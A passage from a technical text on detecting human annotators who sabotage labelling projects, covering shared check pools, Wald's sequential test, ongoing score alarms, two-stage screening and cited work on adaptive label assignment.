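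A pool also removes the problem of disconnected groups. Every annotator shares 15 comparisons with every other, so the interaction graph is a single component in which any three annotators form a triangle. With random assignment and two labels per comparison, each annotator would have to label about 3,000 comparisons to get the same overlap between every pair. The contractors and in-house reviewers from the earlier example would now share comparisons with their own colleagues too, which makes the level of everyone's accuracy identifiable. The three inverters among the five Polish annotators would no longer outvote the two honest ones, because the other 195 annotators would have labelled the same pool. This works only if the pool contains prompts that everybody can read and the three invert those as well.

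If the organisation fears sabotage on a particular subject, it can fill the pool with comparisons on that subject. Fifteen of these comparisons would replace about 1,440 peer labels if the subject makes up 5% of an annotator's randomly assigned work and the annotators are equally good at it.

If the extra labels are concentrated on a pool of comparisons, an annotator who works out which comparisons are in it can label those honestly and invert the rest undetected, because nobody else has labelled the rest. If every comparison has two labels, an annotator can't cheat on any of them without risking detection. A compromise is to give each check comparison ten labels from randomly chosen annotators. Ten labels provide about 83% as much information as a known answer, so each annotator needs 18 check comparisons instead of 15. The organisation then has 360 different check comparisons, and any two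 annotators share fewer than one of them on average.

### Stopping early

Most annotators are honest, and a test of fixed length goes on checking them long after the answer is fairly clear. Abraham Wald's sequential test looks at the evidence after each label and stops as soon as it is strong enough. For gold comparisons it works as follows:

1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1. This ratio says how many times more probable the results are for a full inverter than for an honest annotator.
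2. Multiply it by 3 after each wrong answer and divide it by 3 after each right one.
3. Flag the annotator if the ratio reaches 0.9/0.001 = 900, and clear the annotator if it falls to about 0.1/0.999 = 0.1. These limits correspond to a 90% chance of catching an inverter and one false accusation per 1,000 honest annotators.

On a logarithmic scale the limits are 6.80 and −2.30, and each answer moves the score by ln 3 = 1.10. An honest annotator is right three times out of four, so their score falls by 0.55 per comparison on average, while an inverter's rises by 0.55. Dividing the average final score by the average step gives the expected length of the test:

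honest: (0.999 × 2.30 − 0.001 × 6.80)/0.55 ≈ 4,

inverter: (0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30)/0.55 ≈ 11.

A fixed test needs 15 gold comparisons. The averages for the sequential test ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last answer carries the score past a limit. A rule that counts whole answers avoids this approximation. It clears an annotator who has two more right answers than wrong, and flags one who has seven more wrong than right. This rule takes 4 gold comparisons on average for an honest annotator and 12 for an inverter. It catches 89% of inverters and flags 0.4 per 1,000 honest annotators. A fixed test that catches 89% needs 17 comparisons for every annotator. For the whole project, the sequential rule would use about 800 gold labels instead of 3,400.

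The test is efficient because it distinguishes between only two possibilities. But an annotator who clicks at random has a 78% chance of being cleared, and one who inverts a tenth of their labels is almost always cleared.

A saboteur could also behave well until the organisation has cleared them. To guard against this, the organisation can keep checking, adding one point to the annotator's score for each wrong gold answer and subtracting one for each right answer, but never letting the score fall below zero. It raises an alarm at seven points. Whenever an annotator starts inverting every label, the alarm comes after at most 13 more gold comparisons on average. Honest annotators will eventually set it off too, about once in every 6,500 gold comparisons. If 200 people each get five gold comparisons a week, that is one false alarm every six or seven weeks, so the organisation should investigate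 an alarm before dismissing anyone.

### Checking some annotators more than others

The organisation can use even fewer extra labels if it starts from the peer labels it already has. Suppose it selects everybody with 25 or fewer matches out of 50. This includes about 97% of full inverters but only about 5% of honest annotators, or ten people in the project. Each person selected then labels ten gold comparisons, and the organisation flags anyone who gets four or fewer right. Together, the two steps catch 90% of full inverters and flag about one honest annotator in 1,000, using only about 110 gold labels. The second step needs new labels because many of the people selected for low scores were merely unlucky.

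Some recent projects have used a quick screen to decide which annotators to examine more closely. PrivacyAlign had a language model grade the written explanation that came with each annotation. Its researchers then manually reviewed annotators with many low-quality explanations, and removed all annotations from those whose work they confirmed was poor.

*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, used a language model to re-annotate 5,440 records and compared 44 annotator identities with it. The researchers had committed in advance to flagging only people who did badly against both the model and their peers. The rule flagged nobody because too few records had been labelled by more than one person. The researchers then removed two identities, with six and 24 records, that had done clearly badly against the model alone. So few records would have been weak evidence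 on their own, but the researchers read all 30 and found that the annotators had misread the task.

Theory on adaptive assignment mostly concerns how accurately answers can be inferred. Karger and colleagues prove that, for the worst pool of annotators, adapting can reduce the number of labels needed per item by at most a constant factor. They assume that workers who have proved reliable cannot be given more items later, but an organisation with a stable workforce can return to such workers. They also note that for some pools a trivial adaptive method outperforms every non-adaptive one.

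Assigning labels adaptively helps more when items differ in difficulty. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives an adaptive scheme whose error rate matches the best possible for the hardest mix of items and workers, and finds that non-adaptive schemes do worse. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) applies a version of Wald's test to each item to choose which worker to ask next and when to stop. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (2017) proposes using provisional reliability estimates to decide who gets which task. None of these guarantees limits the risk of accusing an honest annotator. A scheme that sends most of the work to people with high scores also collects little further evidence about people with low scores.

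Annotators who supply a large share of the data also deserve disproportionately more checks. Suppose the organisation wants to catch anyone who inverts 500 labels. Someone who gives 500 labels in total would have to invert all of them, which 15 gold comparisons are enough to catch. Someone who gives 1,000 would have to invert half, which takes 63 comparisons to catch, and someone who gives 5,000 would have to invert only a tenth, which takes 1,480. The number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of labels, so it may be cheaper to limit how much any one person labels. Ten annotators with 500 labels each need 150 checks in total, compared with 1,480 for one annotator with 5,000.
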